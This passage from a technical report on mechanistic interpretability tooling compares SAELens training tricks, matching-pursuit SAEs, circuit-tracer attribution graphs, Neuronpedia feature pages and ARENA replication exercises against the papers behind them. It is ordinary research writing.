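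SAELens can also increase the penalty λ gradually from zero. In the example, λ reaches its full value over the first 5% of training, and the maintainers say that a slow increase helps to avoid dead features. This is probably because new features contribute little to the reconstruction, so a full penalty would suppress them before they became useful. Anthropic's team instead raises λ over the entire run. Given this difference, the exact length of the increase may not matter much, or the best length may depend on the rest of the training setup.

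The learning rate falls linearly over the last 20% of training. The maintainers credit Anthropic with this advice, and Conerly and colleagues give the schedule without explaining it. The usual argument in deep learning is that smaller steps let the weights settle.

The newer JumpReLU architecture needs more settings. It replaces ReLU with a function that passes a number z unchanged if z is above a threshold θ and otherwise returns zero. Each feature learns its own threshold. The difficulty is that a tiny change in θ leaves the output the same for almost every input, so the ordinary gradient is zero. Training therefore uses a substitute. With θ = exp(t), Anthropic's version is

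∂JumpReLU/∂t = −θ/ε if |z − θ| < ε/2, and 0 otherwise

The bandwidth ε determines which inputs can move the threshold θ. When ε is small, the gradient estimate is noisy because few inputs in a batch fall inside the window. Increasing ε steadies the estimate but includes inputs that a small change in θ would not affect.

SAELens supports two sparsity penalties for JumpReLU, one of which is the original from Google DeepMind. The SAELens example for the original sets both the bandwidth and the starting threshold to 0.01, so at first only values between 0.005 and 0.015 can move a threshold. The maintainers find that this version needs a lot of data, ideally at least two billion tokens, 16 times as many as in the main example. If the number of active features has not fallen by the end of training, they suggest a larger bandwidth and perhaps a higher starting threshold. A noisy gradient from the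 narrow window would explain this advice, though the maintainers don't give a reason.

The other penalty comes from Anthropic, and the guide has an example meant to match Anthropic's recipe. Most of the numbers agree, including a bandwidth of 2, but the starting threshold may not. Conerly and colleagues set t, the logarithm of the threshold θ, to 0.1, so θ starts at about 1.1. The SAELens example sets `jumprelu_init_threshold` to 0.1. If this is the threshold itself, as the name suggests, thresholds start at about one-eleventh of the recipe's value. The example also omits setting each feature's initial bias so that the feature fires at a fixed rate, a step Anthropic's team considers important for avoiding dead features.

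Prose recipes also contain errors. Conerly and colleagues first gave the range for the decoder's random starting weights as ±1/n, then corrected it to ±1/√n. For n = 1,024 dimensions, the first version makes the starting weights 32 times too small.

### Which tricks have a known reason

| Trick | What is known about why it works |
|---|---|
| Scale activations to an average length of √n | Reason given: λ stays comparable across models |
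| Penalise features slightly for not firing (Anthropic's "pre-act loss") | Reason given: inactive features receive a gradient |
| Raise the sparsity penalty gradually | Purpose given (fewer dead features), mechanism guessed |
| Lower the learning rate over the last 20% | Reason guessed: smaller steps let the weights settle |
| Use two billion tokens for the original JumpReLU penalty | Reason guessed: few inputs fall inside the narrow window |
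| Avoid bfloat16 for the SAE | Unknown to the maintainers |

The SAELens maintainers report that SAEs often train badly in bfloat16, a number format that saves memory by keeping only two or three significant digits. They write that they "aren't sure" why.

Rounding is one possible explanation. In a unit vector with 1,024 dimensions, a typical entry is about 0.03, and bfloat16 numbers of that size are about 0.00012 apart. At the example's learning rate, one training step usually changes a weight by 0.00005 or less, which is under half the gap, so rounding could cancel the change. Rounding would also explain why the maintainers recommend autocast, which does some of the arithmetic at low precision but keeps the stored weights at full precision. This is only a guess, and the maintainers advise users to compare SAE quality after changing the format.

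Conerly and colleagues say they "haven't extensively ablated" their decisions, so even the tricks they explain well may make little difference. They published the recipe as a useful starting point, which fairly describes most of these settings.

### Matching pursuit in the library and in the papers

SAELens also includes the matching-pursuit SAE, an experimental architecture that *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) introduced. This SAE chooses its features one at a time instead of all at once. It picks the feature whose direction best matches the activation, subtracts that feature's contribution, and repeats on the remainder (the residual). The SAELens maintainers list two main differences from the paper. Their version subtracts a decoder bias from the activation before it starts, and it caps the number of iterations.

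The papers are less clear about this than the list implies. The main text of *From Flat to Hierarchical* describes a fixed number of steps, T. In its experiments on synthetic data, the encoder ran until the residual's length fell below 0.05 or the set of active features stopped changing. In its small language-model experiment, the researchers set the number of active features to 100. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (Costa, Fel and colleagues, 2025), a companion paper from the same group, gives an algorithm that takes both a bias and a number of steps. Both of SAELens's departures therefore appear in the group's publications.

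According to the guide, users who want to match the original paper should set the cap to the number of features in the SAE. This setting is close to the open-ended loop of the synthetic experiments, but not to the language-model experiment.

The stopping rule can change the answer considerably, for example when the feature directions are D₁ = (1, 0) and D₂ = (−0.6, 0.8) and the activation is (1, 1).

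1. D₁ matches best, with a dot product of 1. Subtracting it leaves (0, 1).
2. D₂ now matches best, with 0.8. Subtracting 0.8 × D₂ leaves (0.48, 0.36).
3. D₁ matches best again, with 0.48.

By default, the SAELens encoder stops when a feature comes up a second time. Stopping before using the repeat leaves 18% of the activation's squared length unexplained, while always taking four steps leaves 2.3% with the same two features active. Both methods follow a rule that the group published.

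The residual threshold from the synthetic experiments does not transfer easily either, because SAELens does not scale it to the size of the activations. The maintainers say that some models and layers may need a value of 10 or even 50. At the synthetic experiments' value of 0.05, the encoder would probably take a very long time to stop.

Whether an implementation counts as the published method depends on which claim the reader wants to use. *From Flat to Hierarchical* proves that each residual is orthogonal to the feature just removed, and that the residual never grows. Both results hold for SAELens's version if each feature direction has length one, because neither depends on the starting point or the number of steps. The paper also proves that the reconstruction approaches the best one the features allow as the number of steps goes to infinity, but this guarantee is lost when the number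 of steps is capped. For a benchmark result, the stopping rule is part of the method, so a description that says only "a matching-pursuit SAE from SAELens" is incomplete.

### Configuration files as records of method

SAELens saves an SAE's training settings in a file called `cfg.json`, beside the weights. The maintainers encourage newcomers to copy the values from a published SAE's file as a starting point. The file records details that a paper might omit for space.

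One public example of this kind of copying is *sae_lens_final*, an SAE for the residual stream of GPT-2 Small that the user BayesianMonster shared on Hugging Face. Its file lists 122,880,000 training tokens, λ = 5, a learning rate of 0.00005, a penalty warm-up of 1,500 steps and a decay over the last 6,000. These all match the guide's example, and the project name in the file is "sae_lens_tutorial". The user moved to a larger model and a different kind of activation but kept the numbers. They may suit GPT-2 well, but the file contains no sign that anyone tried others.

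The file is also less complete than it looks, because it stores values but not how the code used them. It gives a final learning rate of 0.000005, a tenth of the starting rate, whereas Anthropic's recipe decays to zero. A reader would need the source code of SAELens 3.9.1, the version named in the file, to find out whether the program used that value on this schedule. The options for loading the language model are empty, so whether TransformerLens centred the activations depends on which loading function SAELens called and on that function's defaults. The file does not give the TransformerLens version.

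SAELens saves an SAE trained with BatchTopK, another recent design, as a JumpReLU SAE so that it can process one input at a time. The saved model works properly, but its architecture label can mislead users about how it was trained.

These records also need maintenance. Bloom uploaded the GPT-2 SAEs again as *GPT2-Small-SAEs-Reformatted*, noting that loading them "won't require old code". Users would otherwise have needed an old version of the library to open the weights.

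### Using an SAE on activations it was not trained for

SAELens accepts activations from any library if they have the right number of dimensions. This makes SAEs easy to share, but checking the number of dimensions cannot detect a mismatch in centring.

Suppose someone trains an SAE on centred activations and someone else applies it to the raw model. Each raw vector equals the centred one plus its mean m in every entry. The input to feature i's ReLU therefore changes by

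m × (sum of the entries in row i of W)

This sum had no effect during training, because the entries of every input summed to zero, up to a constant that the bias could absorb. The loss did not keep the sum small, so features can shift by very different amounts.

Take the raw vector (4, 0, 2), whose centred version is (2, −2, 0), and three features, each with a bias of −1 (and c = 0):

| Encoder row | Strength on centred vector | Strength on raw vector |
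|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 1) | 1 | 5 |
| (0, −1, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| (1, −1, 0) | 3 | 3 |

One feature fires five times as strongly, another stops firing and the third does not change. A researcher looking at the raw model would see a plausible but wrong list of active features. The measured reconstruction error would also rise, because even a perfect reconstruction of the centred vector misses the raw one by a squared distance of 12, although this difference does not affect GPT-2's output. Someone who knows about the problem can easily fix it by subtracting each vector's mean before passing it to the SAE.

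SAELens users can avoid the mismatch during training by switching off centring when they load the model, which is "often best" according to the guide. The maintainers give no reason there, but compatibility with other libraries would be a good one.

The closest documented case among public GPT-2 SAEs involves text length, not centring. After Bloom released SAEs for all 12 layers, another researcher tested two of them with separate code and found a much higher language model loss when the SAE's reconstruction replaced the real activation. Bloom had reported losses between 3.3 and 3.6, compared with 3.3 for the unmodified model.

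In the comments, the two of them considered whether the cause was the wrong hook, a different dataset, padding tokens or a disagreement about the decoder bias. Bloom briefly thought it was the bias, then found that correcting for it helped with some SAEs but not others. Logan Riggs, a third researcher, worked out that the cause was text length. Bloom had trained and tested the SAEs on texts of 128 tokens, and the other researcher had used longer ones. The results agreed when texts were limited to 128 tokens.

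Bloom's list of training settings in the post left out the context size. GPT-2 adds a learned vector for each position in the text, and the SAEs were not trained on the vectors for later positions, which is probably why they failed there. It took three people with two codebases to find the cause. Neuronpedia's *0-RES-JB*, the page for one of these SAEs, now lists a context size of 128 with the other settings.

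### How the first outside groups learned to train SAEs

Many of these tricks date from late 2023 and early 2024, when researchers outside Anthropic tried to repeat its results. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) had used an SAE to extract interpretable features from a one-layer model. They resampled dead features, giving them new weights during training so that they might become active. Nanda (2023) replicated the work with new code and released the code and trained weights with *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic’s Dictionary Learning Paper*.

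The paper's resampling scheme was complicated, so Nanda replaced it with a simple one that gave rare features new random weights. About 60% of the features ended up firing on fewer than one token in 10,000. In the Anthropic SAE that he used for comparison, 4% were dead and another 7% were extremely rare. Nanda suspected that the simpler scheme was responsible for the high share of rare features. The code reset features that fired less than once in 100,000 tokens, but after about 1.6 billion tokens of training the rare features drifted above that cut-off and were no longer reset.

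Arthur Conmy then tested several tricks separately in *My best guess at the important tricks for training 1L SAEs*. With about 131,000 features, a version of Anthropic's resampling preserved much more of the language model's performance than plain random weights did. This supports Nanda's suspicion and means that a step in the paper that looked fussy mattered. Conmy also found that lowering the learning rate and raising it again helped, both at the start and after each resampling. Anthropic's paper did not include that step, but Sam Marks had added it to another codebase at about the same time.

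Conmy's results did not support one piece of advice about batching. According to a comment under Bloom's post, Anthropic's researchers had told Nanda to avoid putting many tokens from the same prompt into one batch. Nanda's code therefore stored activations from many prompts and shuffled them, and both Bloom and Conmy adopted this approach. Conmy expected much worse results without shuffling, but the three SAEs trained without it did at least as well as the best of the others. This is weak evidence against the advice, because most of Conmy's runs used 245 million tokens, compared with 20 billion at Anthropic, some stopped early, and an early result on another model was ambiguous. Conmy did not recommend giving up shuffling. But the trick had spread through personal contact and then through code, with no published measurement of how much it helped.

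Bloom trained SAEs on GPT-2 using "ghost gradients", an extra loss term suggested by Anthropic that trains dead features to fit whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct. Bloom also halved the number of features to about 25,000, and got very few dead ones. Within a day of the post, a reader found a bug in the code. It applied a ReLU to the dead features before the exponential function meant to revive them. Since a dead feature's input is negative, the ReLU turned it into zero and blocked the gradient. Bloom reran the experiments and concluded that much of the improvement first credited to ghost gradients came from using fewer features, though a correct version did reduce dead features further. The reader could find the bug only because the code was public, since no description of the method would have revealed it.

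The replications also produced new findings. Nanda noticed that the encoder directions of the very rare features were almost identical, even between SAEs that started from different random weights. *Dying Features in Dictionary Learning*, a note by Anthropic's Templeton, Batson and Henighan, credited him with the observation and took up the problem.

Practice has since moved away from resampling and ghost gradients. Anthropic's 2025 recipe includes neither and relies on the pre-act loss, the choice of starting biases and a gradual penalty. SAELens labels the classic SAE a legacy architecture and recommends JumpReLU or BatchTopK for most purposes. BatchTopK keeps a fixed average number of features active across each batch, so users don't have to tune or warm up λ, on which the old trade-off between dead and dense features depended heavily. They still have to choose how many features should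 be active, and SAELens provides a default of 100 but no rule for choosing.

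## What the circuit-tracing release and Neuronpedia add to the papers

While the tricks in SAELens came from many groups over several years, the circuit-tracer library packages a single method that one laboratory had already described at length. In March 2025, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues explained in *Circuit Tracing* how Anthropic builds attribution graphs. Two months later, circuit-tracer made the method available for open models. Comparing the paper with the library is a good way to find out what a public release adds to a careful paper, and what only the method's inventors still have.

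### How circuit-tracer builds a graph

An attribution graph covers one prediction on one prompt. Its nodes include input tokens, features, error terms and the most likely next tokens, and its edges are the direct effects between nodes.

The library first replaces the output of every MLP with a transcoder's reconstruction of it. A per-layer transcoder predicts the output of one MLP. In a cross-layer transcoder, the features that read from layer k also contribute to the output of every later MLP, so the reconstruction at layer ℓ is

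ŷ_ℓ = Σ_{k≤ℓ} V_{k→ℓ} f_k

where f_k contains the strengths of the features at layer k and V_{k→ℓ} their output directions for layer ℓ. One cross-layer feature can do the work of a chain of similar features in successive layers, which makes the graph smaller.

These reconstructions are imperfect. When Ameisen and colleagues ran an 18-layer research model on reconstructions alone, it kept its original top prediction on only half of a set of moderately hard prompts. Each graph therefore includes an error node for every layer and token position, equal to the true MLP output minus the reconstruction. With these errors added back, the calculation exactly matches the original model's on the prompt being traced. Error nodes have no incoming edges, so a path traced backward ends when it reaches one.

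The library then runs the prompt once, stores every attention weight and the number each normaliser divides by, and treats these as constants too. This makes the input to each feature a sum of what earlier nodes wrote to the residual stream. Attribution graphs therefore always follow the fixed-divisor convention, which affects how large each contribution looks.

Freezing attention hides more, because the graph shows what information a head moved but not why it attended there. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a text that mentions Aunt Sally and later ends on the word "Aunt". The graph traces the prediction "Sally" to the earlier "Sally" but leaves out the interesting step, in which a head attends to that word because it follows "Aunt". They write that in many cases like this their graphs are "essentially useless".

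To compute the edges, the library runs one backward pass for each target node t, using the procedure that computes gradients in training. The pass shows how much the input to t would change for each unit of every earlier node s, a number w_{s→t}. The edge from a feature s with strength f_s is

edge(s→t) = f_s × w_{s→t}

The pass does not go back through any MLP, so it counts only direct effects, not those that act through other features. The edges into a feature add up to its input before the activation function, apart from constant biases.

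Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the last step is pruning. The algorithm ignores signs and turns the edges into each node into shares that add up to one. If A is the matrix of shares, with one row per target, then

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

gives the influence of every node on every other along paths of any length. Averaging the rows for the output tokens, weighted by their probabilities, gives each node a score for its influence on the prediction. The algorithm keeps the highest-scoring nodes up to a set share of the total influence, then prunes the edges in a similar way.

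Ameisen and colleagues published pseudocode for this step, but it multiplies B by the token probabilities in the wrong order, which measures the influence of the output tokens on everything else. Output tokens have no outgoing edges, so a literal translation gives every node a score of zero. A programmer would quickly notice the error and could easily fix it, but someone who installs a working library never encounters it.

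### The settings a user inherits

By default, circuit-tracer explains the ten most likely next tokens, or as many as it takes to reach 95% of the probability, whichever is fewer. Hanna and colleagues chart the model's five most likely tokens for a prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas. "Austin" has 44.1%, "not" 7.7%, "the" 5.3%, "Texas" 4.1% and "Fort" 3.6%. The next five have at most 3.6% each, so the top ten fall short of 95% and the limit of ten applies. The pruning step gives "Austin" over half the weight, but it also keeps some nodes because they support words like "not". A user who wants to know why the model ranks "Austin" above "Texas" can instead have the tool explain the difference between the two logits, the measure used in the John-and-Mary experiment.

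The pruning thresholds differ between the papers and the software. Ameisen and colleagues kept about 80% of the node influence and 98% of the edge influence, which typically left a tenth of the nodes and a five-hundredth of the edges. They chose these values by hand and call them "arbitrary". The example code in the library paper uses 0.8 for nodes and 0.95 for edges. The command-line tool by Hanna and colleagues defaults to 0.8 and 0.98 in the circuit-tracer package on PyPI, Python's public package index. That package comes from a fork, so its defaults may differ from those in the main repository. Someone who copies the library paper's example will get fewer edges than someone who runs the packaged command with its defaults on the same prompt.

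An example shows what pruning can hide. Suppose the model is certain of its next token, and the only features feeding that token's logit are A, which contributes +6, and B, which contributes −2. A receives 3 from feature C and 1 from feature D, while B, C and D have no inputs.

| Feature | Influence on the prediction | Share of total | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6/8 = 0.75 | 43% | 43% |
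| C | 0.75 × 3/4 = 0.56 | 32% | 75% |
| B | 2/8 = 0.25 | 14% | 89% |
| D | 0.75 × 1/4 = 0.19 | 11% | 100% |

At a node threshold of 0.8, the graph keeps A and C and drops B, because B would take the total past 80%. The user sees a chain from C to A to the prediction, with no sign of B, which cut the logit from 6 to 4. The graph includes B when the threshold is 0.9.

The influence score has some support. Ameisen and colleagues removed features one at a time on 20 prompts and compared the effect on later features with the influence scores in the graph. The rank correlation was 0.72.

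The PyPI package also limits a graph to 7,500 features. Anthropic's transcoders had about a hundred active features per token, and at that rate a prompt of around 75 tokens would reach the limit.

### Two case studies and the links behind them

Hanna and colleagues test the library by repeating two findings from Anthropic's work on Claude 3.5 Haiku, using Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. In the first, the model appears to get from Dallas to Austin through an intermediate step, Texas. They found Texas features in the graph for the Dallas prompt and California features in the graph for a similar prompt about Oakland. They ran the Dallas prompt again, multiplying the Texas features by −4 and setting the California features to ten times their original strength. The top prediction changed from "Austin" to "Sacramento", which had a probability of 30%.

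The second prompt is an unfinished Spanish sentence about which sport Michael Jordan plays. The graph has separate groups of features for basketball and for the language. When the language features were set to −2 times their strength, the model continued in English. The researchers labelled this group "Spanish / non-English text". The experiment doesn't show whether the features represent Spanish specifically or non-English text in general, because suppressing either kind could produce English.

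Ameisen and colleagues say that setting a feature to zero was often not enough to switch it off. They needed negative multiples, probably because their features capture only part of a mechanism, and they chose the strengths by trial. They also warn that the direct effect of one feature on another will almost always pass this kind of test, because the same frozen weights determine both the edge and the result. Only indirect effects, such as a changed prediction, really test the graph. A newcomer running the demonstration notebook could easily miss this kind of judgement.

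The library paper links to both graphs on Neuronpedia, and each web address records choices that the text leaves out, namely the pinned nodes, the groups, their labels and the pruning level. The Dallas graph opens at a pruning level of 0.6 and the Spanish one at 0.7, so the authors were looking at sparser graphs than their example code produces. The Texas group has six features from layers 4 to 20, all at the word "Dallas". One of them also fires at the last word of the prompt. The researchers pinned it there but left it out of the group, and the link doesn't show why.

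The link also helps resolve an inconsistency in the paper. The text gives the prompt as "Fact: The capital of the state containing Dallas is", but the chart of probabilities words it differently, putting the state first. The token positions in the link match the text, so at least the graph came from that version.

The other inconsistency concerns the transcoders. According to the text, the Dallas study used cross-layer transcoders with 2.5 million features, or about 96,000 per layer, but all the features in the linked graph have numbers below 16,000. One of them, number 5943 in layer 21, also appears in *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method*, a post by Neuronpedia's founder. Lin (2025) identifies it there as part of Gemma Scope, a set of per-layer transcoders from Google DeepMind. The linked graph was therefore almost certainly made with different transcoders than the text describes. This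 hardly threatens the finding, since the Texas step seems to appear with both kinds, but someone trying to match the published numbers would need to know about the difference.

### What the release added, and what stayed at Anthropic

Anthropic's paper already came with code for the interactive interface, pseudocode for pruning, and advice on training transcoders. The interface was a simplified version of the one Anthropic used internally, and the paper lists some of the analysis tools missing from the simplified version. The May release mainly added a program that computes graphs, along with transcoders to use with it.

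The transcoders may have been the more valuable part. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder on an H100, a data-centre GPU, takes about 210 hours for Gemma 2 2B with 2 million features, and 3,844 hours for a 9-billion-parameter model with 5 million features. Anthropic launched the library with support for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, using the Gemma Scope transcoders for Gemma. Hanna and colleagues later supplied cross-layer transcoders for both families and per-layer ones for Qwen3 models of up to 14 billion parameters. A user can now trace a prompt in Gemma 2 2B on a free online GPU, or on Neuronpedia without writing code.

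The release does not include Claude 3.5 Haiku, the 18-layer research model or the transcoders for either, the largest of which had 30 million features. Neuronpedia hosts the paper's Haiku graphs, so anyone can open one, inspect the features and group them differently. But only Anthropic can trace a new prompt or change a feature and see the effect.

Skill in reading a graph is also hard to release. A pruned graph often has hundreds of nodes, and researchers make sense of it by grouping features into "supernodes" such as the Texas group. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate this by clustering, but no method produced all the groupings they needed. Their criteria changed with the prompt and with the claim they wanted to make, and they call the process "inherently somewhat subjective". *Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting*, an attempt to replace the manual work, cites an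 estimate that an experienced person needs about two hours per prompt.

Experts also mislabel features. When Ameisen and colleagues checked every feature for addition problems against all pairs of two-digit numbers, they found that several labels based on example texts alone were wrong. For instance, they had mistaken a feature that detects a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 for one that detects any sum ending in 5. They doubt that anyone does better with vaguer subjects such as refusal, where no such check exists.

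Some of this skill has spread by other routes. Anthropic helped other organisations directly, and *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity* (Lin, 2025) announced a two-part video series in which researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Goodfire, an interpretability company, generate and analyse graphs. Watching experts work is fairly close to visiting a laboratory with a working laser, except that the viewer can't ask questions. The videos probably teach grouping better than the code does, because the code starts with a list of features to change, after the grouping has been done.

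### Other implementations and the joint report of August 2025

When Hanna and Piotrowski began, no public code for the method existed. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, wrote its own library, attribute, at about the same time. The attribute library supported cross-layer transcoders, while circuit-tracer at first supported only per-layer ones. Goodfire wrote a third version for internal use.

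The three groups published *The Circuits Research Landscape* jointly with Google DeepMind and Decode Research in August 2025. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues conclude there that the new implementations reproduced many of the original findings, though the behaviours in small models were often less "exciting" than those in Haiku. This is good evidence that the method does not depend on Anthropic's own software, but weaker evidence that the paper alone was enough, because Anthropic had helped the other groups. A stricter test of the code would be to run two libraries on the same prompt with the same transcoders and compare the edges.

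The most informative replication, Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, used a task with a known answer. The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder on GPT-2 Small and traced the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". Earlier work had found neurons that promote years later than the starting year. Goodfire's most influential feature seemed to match, because in its top example texts it fired before large numbers in lists of dates. But when the researchers varied the starting year, the feature promoted much the same late years each time, and could promote 62 even when the war began in 1790. The example texts alone would not have revealed this problem. The researchers suggest that the feature may only work in combination with others, but they are not sure.

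The joint report mostly supports Anthropic's training choices. Cross-layer transcoders generally had higher replacement scores than per-layer ones, though not dramatically, even with the same number of parameters. The replacement score is the share of influence on the prediction that comes from input tokens rather than error nodes. Ameisen and colleagues had also found cross-layer transcoders at least as good for the same training compute.

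The two documents differ on shuffling. Ameisen and colleagues shuffle their training data token by token and report "significantly worse performance" without it. Lindsey and colleagues find that skipping it has little effect on the final result, though training becomes less stable, and they suggest that large batches may make it less important. Conmy's earlier, small experiment with SAEs had also suggested that skipping it makes little difference. The two documents share several authors, so the disagreement is unlikely to come from a misunderstanding of the method. Shuffling matters for storage, because the activations for a full shuffle of a billion tokens from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model take up over 130 terabytes. EleutherAI's training library, clt-training, avoids storing them by computing activations during training, so it cannot shuffle at all.

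The report also offers evidence about why SAEs often train badly in bfloat16. Lindsey and colleagues could keep transcoder weights in 16 bits only with stochastic rounding and a full-precision optimiser. Stochastic rounding rounds up or down at random, with the nearer value more likely, so many tiny updates still add up. The result fits the guess that ordinary rounding discards these updates.

Other findings show that transcoders can improve on one measure without producing better graphs. Adding a direct linear path to per-layer transcoders reduced their reconstruction error but did not clearly improve the graphs. The team also fine-tuned transcoders so that a model running on them would predict more like the original. The gap between the two models' predictions fell from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score worsened from 0.723 to 0.705. The "pre-act loss" in Anthropic's recipe, which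 keeps features from dying, can preserve features that contribute nothing. The report also describes a new technique of training transcoders with five to ten times more active features than the final graph should have, then pruning the rest.

Lindsey and colleagues also acknowledge that a graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but not directly how it adds any two numbers. Other researchers have found evidence that models arrange numbers along a helix and add them using a kind of trigonometry. In attribution graphs, addition instead looks like a set of lookup tables, possibly because training rewards transcoders for preserving information but not its geometry. A user who knows only the library would have no reason to suspect that the model may arrange numbers along a helix.

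### What Neuronpedia's pages contain and teach

Neuronpedia gives every feature its own page and permanent link. The page shows the texts on which the feature fires most strongly, the tokens it makes more or less likely, and how often it fires. It also has a box for testing new text and, usually, an explanation written by a language model. For example, the page for one feature in the small model Pythia-70M has the explanation "references to the significance or necessity of various concepts and actions". It lists the explainer model, GPT-4o mini, and the source of the examples, 32,768 passages of 128 tokens each from a public dataset. The label "No Scores" under the explanation means that nobody has recorded how well the explanation predicts the feature's behaviour.

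These pages encourage users to begin with the strongest examples and look for what they have in common. That works well for features that respond to a particular word but badly for features that predict the next token, because the strongest examples of the latter end in all sorts of words. Lin describes a feature that the older explanation method labelled "citation numbers". In every example, the token *after* the strongest one was 8. Neuronpedia's newer method also gives the explainer the tokens that follow the strongest ones and the tokens that the feature promotes, and it produced the label "say 8". Anthropic's researchers use the same "say" labels for this type of feature, and Neuronpedia has in effect made them a convention.

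The newer method also uses very short labels, so that they fit in a graph. The label for feature 5943 from the Dallas graph changed from a mixture of locations, political words and code to the single word "cities". Hanna and colleagues put the feature in a group labelled "capital cities / say a capital city", which is narrower and describes what the feature does in that prompt. Lin acknowledges that short labels may miss subtle patterns in longer texts, though no clear case had turned up by June 2025. The addition mistakes at Anthropic and the 1711 feature at Goodfire are reasons to treat any label as a first guess.

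The layout of a Neuronpedia page depends on assumptions about the model. In April 2026, Lin and colleagues added an OpenAI model trained only on Python code, in which negative activations carry meaning as well as positive ones. One neuron was strongly positive on the keyword `for` and strongly negative on the function `sorted`. A standard page would have shown only half of this, so the team built a version that shows both ends. They also had to write a new explainer, because the existing ones gave labels like "snippets of code". Unfamiliar words in the example dataset made the top examples unreadable, so the team removed them. The published model included none of these changes.

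Attribution graphs have their own pages on Neuronpedia, and users had generated almost 5,000 graphs by June 2025 and over 7,000 by August. Users can save and share groupings of a graph's nodes, and since August 2025 they can test them on the site. Suppressing the Texas group in the Dallas graph changes the model's output to "Albany", the capital of New York, which supports the interpretation that the model identifies the state in a separate step. The site also accepts graphs from other software if they follow a file format based on Anthropic's, and it has shown graphs from Goodfire and EleutherAI in the same interface. Research teams with separate code can therefore compare results easily, but the same display choices affect how they all see those results.

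The April 2026 update filled part of the largest gap in the graphs. OpenMOSS, a team at Fudan University, had extended the method to attention, and Neuronpedia can now generate the team's graphs for Qwen3 1.7B. Triangular nodes represent attention features, and selecting one lists the pairs of features that made it attend from one position to another. This should help with cases like Aunt Sally. Outside groups have also built on the original library. In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Harrasse and colleagues (2026) released software that trains cross-layer transcoders and passes them to circuit-tracer to compute the graphs.

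By late November 2026, Neuronpedia held more than five terabytes of activations, explanations and other data, and users could search over 50 million features and other vectors. The collection included SAEs for recent open models such as Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5. Many of the year's additions came from other methods, including HeadVis, a browser for more than 36,000 attention heads in 37 models, and a set of natural language autoencoders, which translate a model's activations into text. A volunteer trained a small autoencoder of this kind on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, and Neuronpedia's *Jacobian Lens* reports that it handled simple concepts but could not replicate Anthropic's finding that a model plans ahead when it writes poetry.

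On 9 November, Neuronpedia announced pages for 8.6 million neurons from nine models and 1.3 million community explanations. Neurons are usually harder to read than transcoder features, but using them requires no extra training and leaves no reconstruction error. Ameisen and colleagues had expected that even graphs made from raw neurons would produce "plenty of interesting insights".

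## When a course exercise counts as a replication: the case of ARENA

ARENA students spend a good part of the interpretability chapter rebuilding published results, and they often finish with a chart that matches one in a paper. Whether such an exercise counts as a replication depends mostly on whether the student could have discovered that the paper was wrong. If every finished exercise met this standard, the findings in the course would be among the best tested in the field.

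### Four ways to repeat a result

Reproduction means rerunning the original code and data to obtain the same result. Replication means testing a published claim again with newly written code, new data or a new model. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) instead uses "replication" for conducting exactly the same study and "reproduction" for repeating it under varied conditions. Readers therefore have to check what a team did as well as which term it used.

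Courses also include guided rebuilds and extensions. In a guided rebuild, a student writes code for an existing result, with instructions, tests and a model solution at hand. An extension tests whether a finding holds for a model that the original claim did not cover. Whether a test on a new model is an extension or a replication therefore depends on how broad the claim was. Failing to find the result in Llama counts against a claim about large language models in general, but if the claim was only about Claude, it shows that the finding does not extend to Llama.

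| | What success shows | What failure may show |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduction | The released code produces the published numbers | The release is incomplete, or the paper misdescribes the experiment |
| Replication | The claim does not depend on one team's code or data | The claim is wrong, or the new team missed an unstated step |
| Guided rebuild | The student can carry out the method, and the course code still runs | The student made a mistake, or the course has a bug |
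| Extension to a new model | The finding holds more widely | The finding has a limit, or the method needs adjusting |

Extensions are easy to mislabel as replications. *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* reports a negative result for an Anthropic finding that Claude models can to some extent report on their own internal states. Despite the title, the author draws a conclusion about the finding's scope, that introspection is not a general property of large models after post-training, and suspects that something particular to Anthropic's training or to frontier Claude models produces it. But the post also cites researchers who found signs of introspection in open models, including a smaller Llama, using a softer measure that looks at shifts in the logits instead of the model's sampled answers. The negative result may therefore partly reflect the stricter criterion.

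### How McDougall makes an exercise set

Callum McDougall, who has written much of ARENA's interpretability material, develops exercises in three steps. He starts from something concrete, ideally a self-contained notebook with visible output. He then replicates the main results in his own notebook, writing explanations to himself whenever something is unclear. Finally, he turns that notebook into exercises. He sees no reason to make the replication harder than necessary, so he borrows any code he can find. For each of the three sets described below, he did most of the replication in one intense weekend.

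If McDougall got stuck during the replication and later found his mistake, he will probably turn the problem into a hint. This makes the course a good carrier of relational tacit knowledge, the kind people could write down. Unlike the experts in Collins's laser study, McDougall has a good idea of what a learner needs to know, because he writes his hints while he still remembers what confused him.

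A student who reads a hint gets past the difficulty, though, without learning whether the cause was a vague paper, a quirk of the library or a mistake by McDougall. This hardly matters for learning the method, but it matters a lot for judging the paper, because a step that readers cannot work out from the text is evidence of how well the paper describes its method.

### Indirect objects, superposition and function vectors

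The indirect-object exercises cover the circuit that GPT-2 Small uses for the John-and-Mary task. McDougall began with Nanda's TransformerLens notebook, *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, and took the rest directly from the paper. He had already heard a talk on the circuit at one bootcamp and explained it to participants at another in early 2023.

Most of the new code was for path patching, a more selective version of activation swapping. An ordinary swap changes what a head sends to every later layer. Path patching changes only what one chosen receiver gets. In the simplest version the receiver is the final residual stream:

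1. Run both prompts and store their activations.
2. Run the first prompt again, giving the chosen head its output from the second prompt and holding every other head at its stored value.
3. Measure the change in the difference between the two names' logits.

Because the other heads cannot react, the change excludes any effect that passes through them. McDougall found that the method had many variants, some complicated, so he made this version the first exercise. He then combined the variants in a function that rebuilt the paper's bar chart of how much each head in the circuit is needed.

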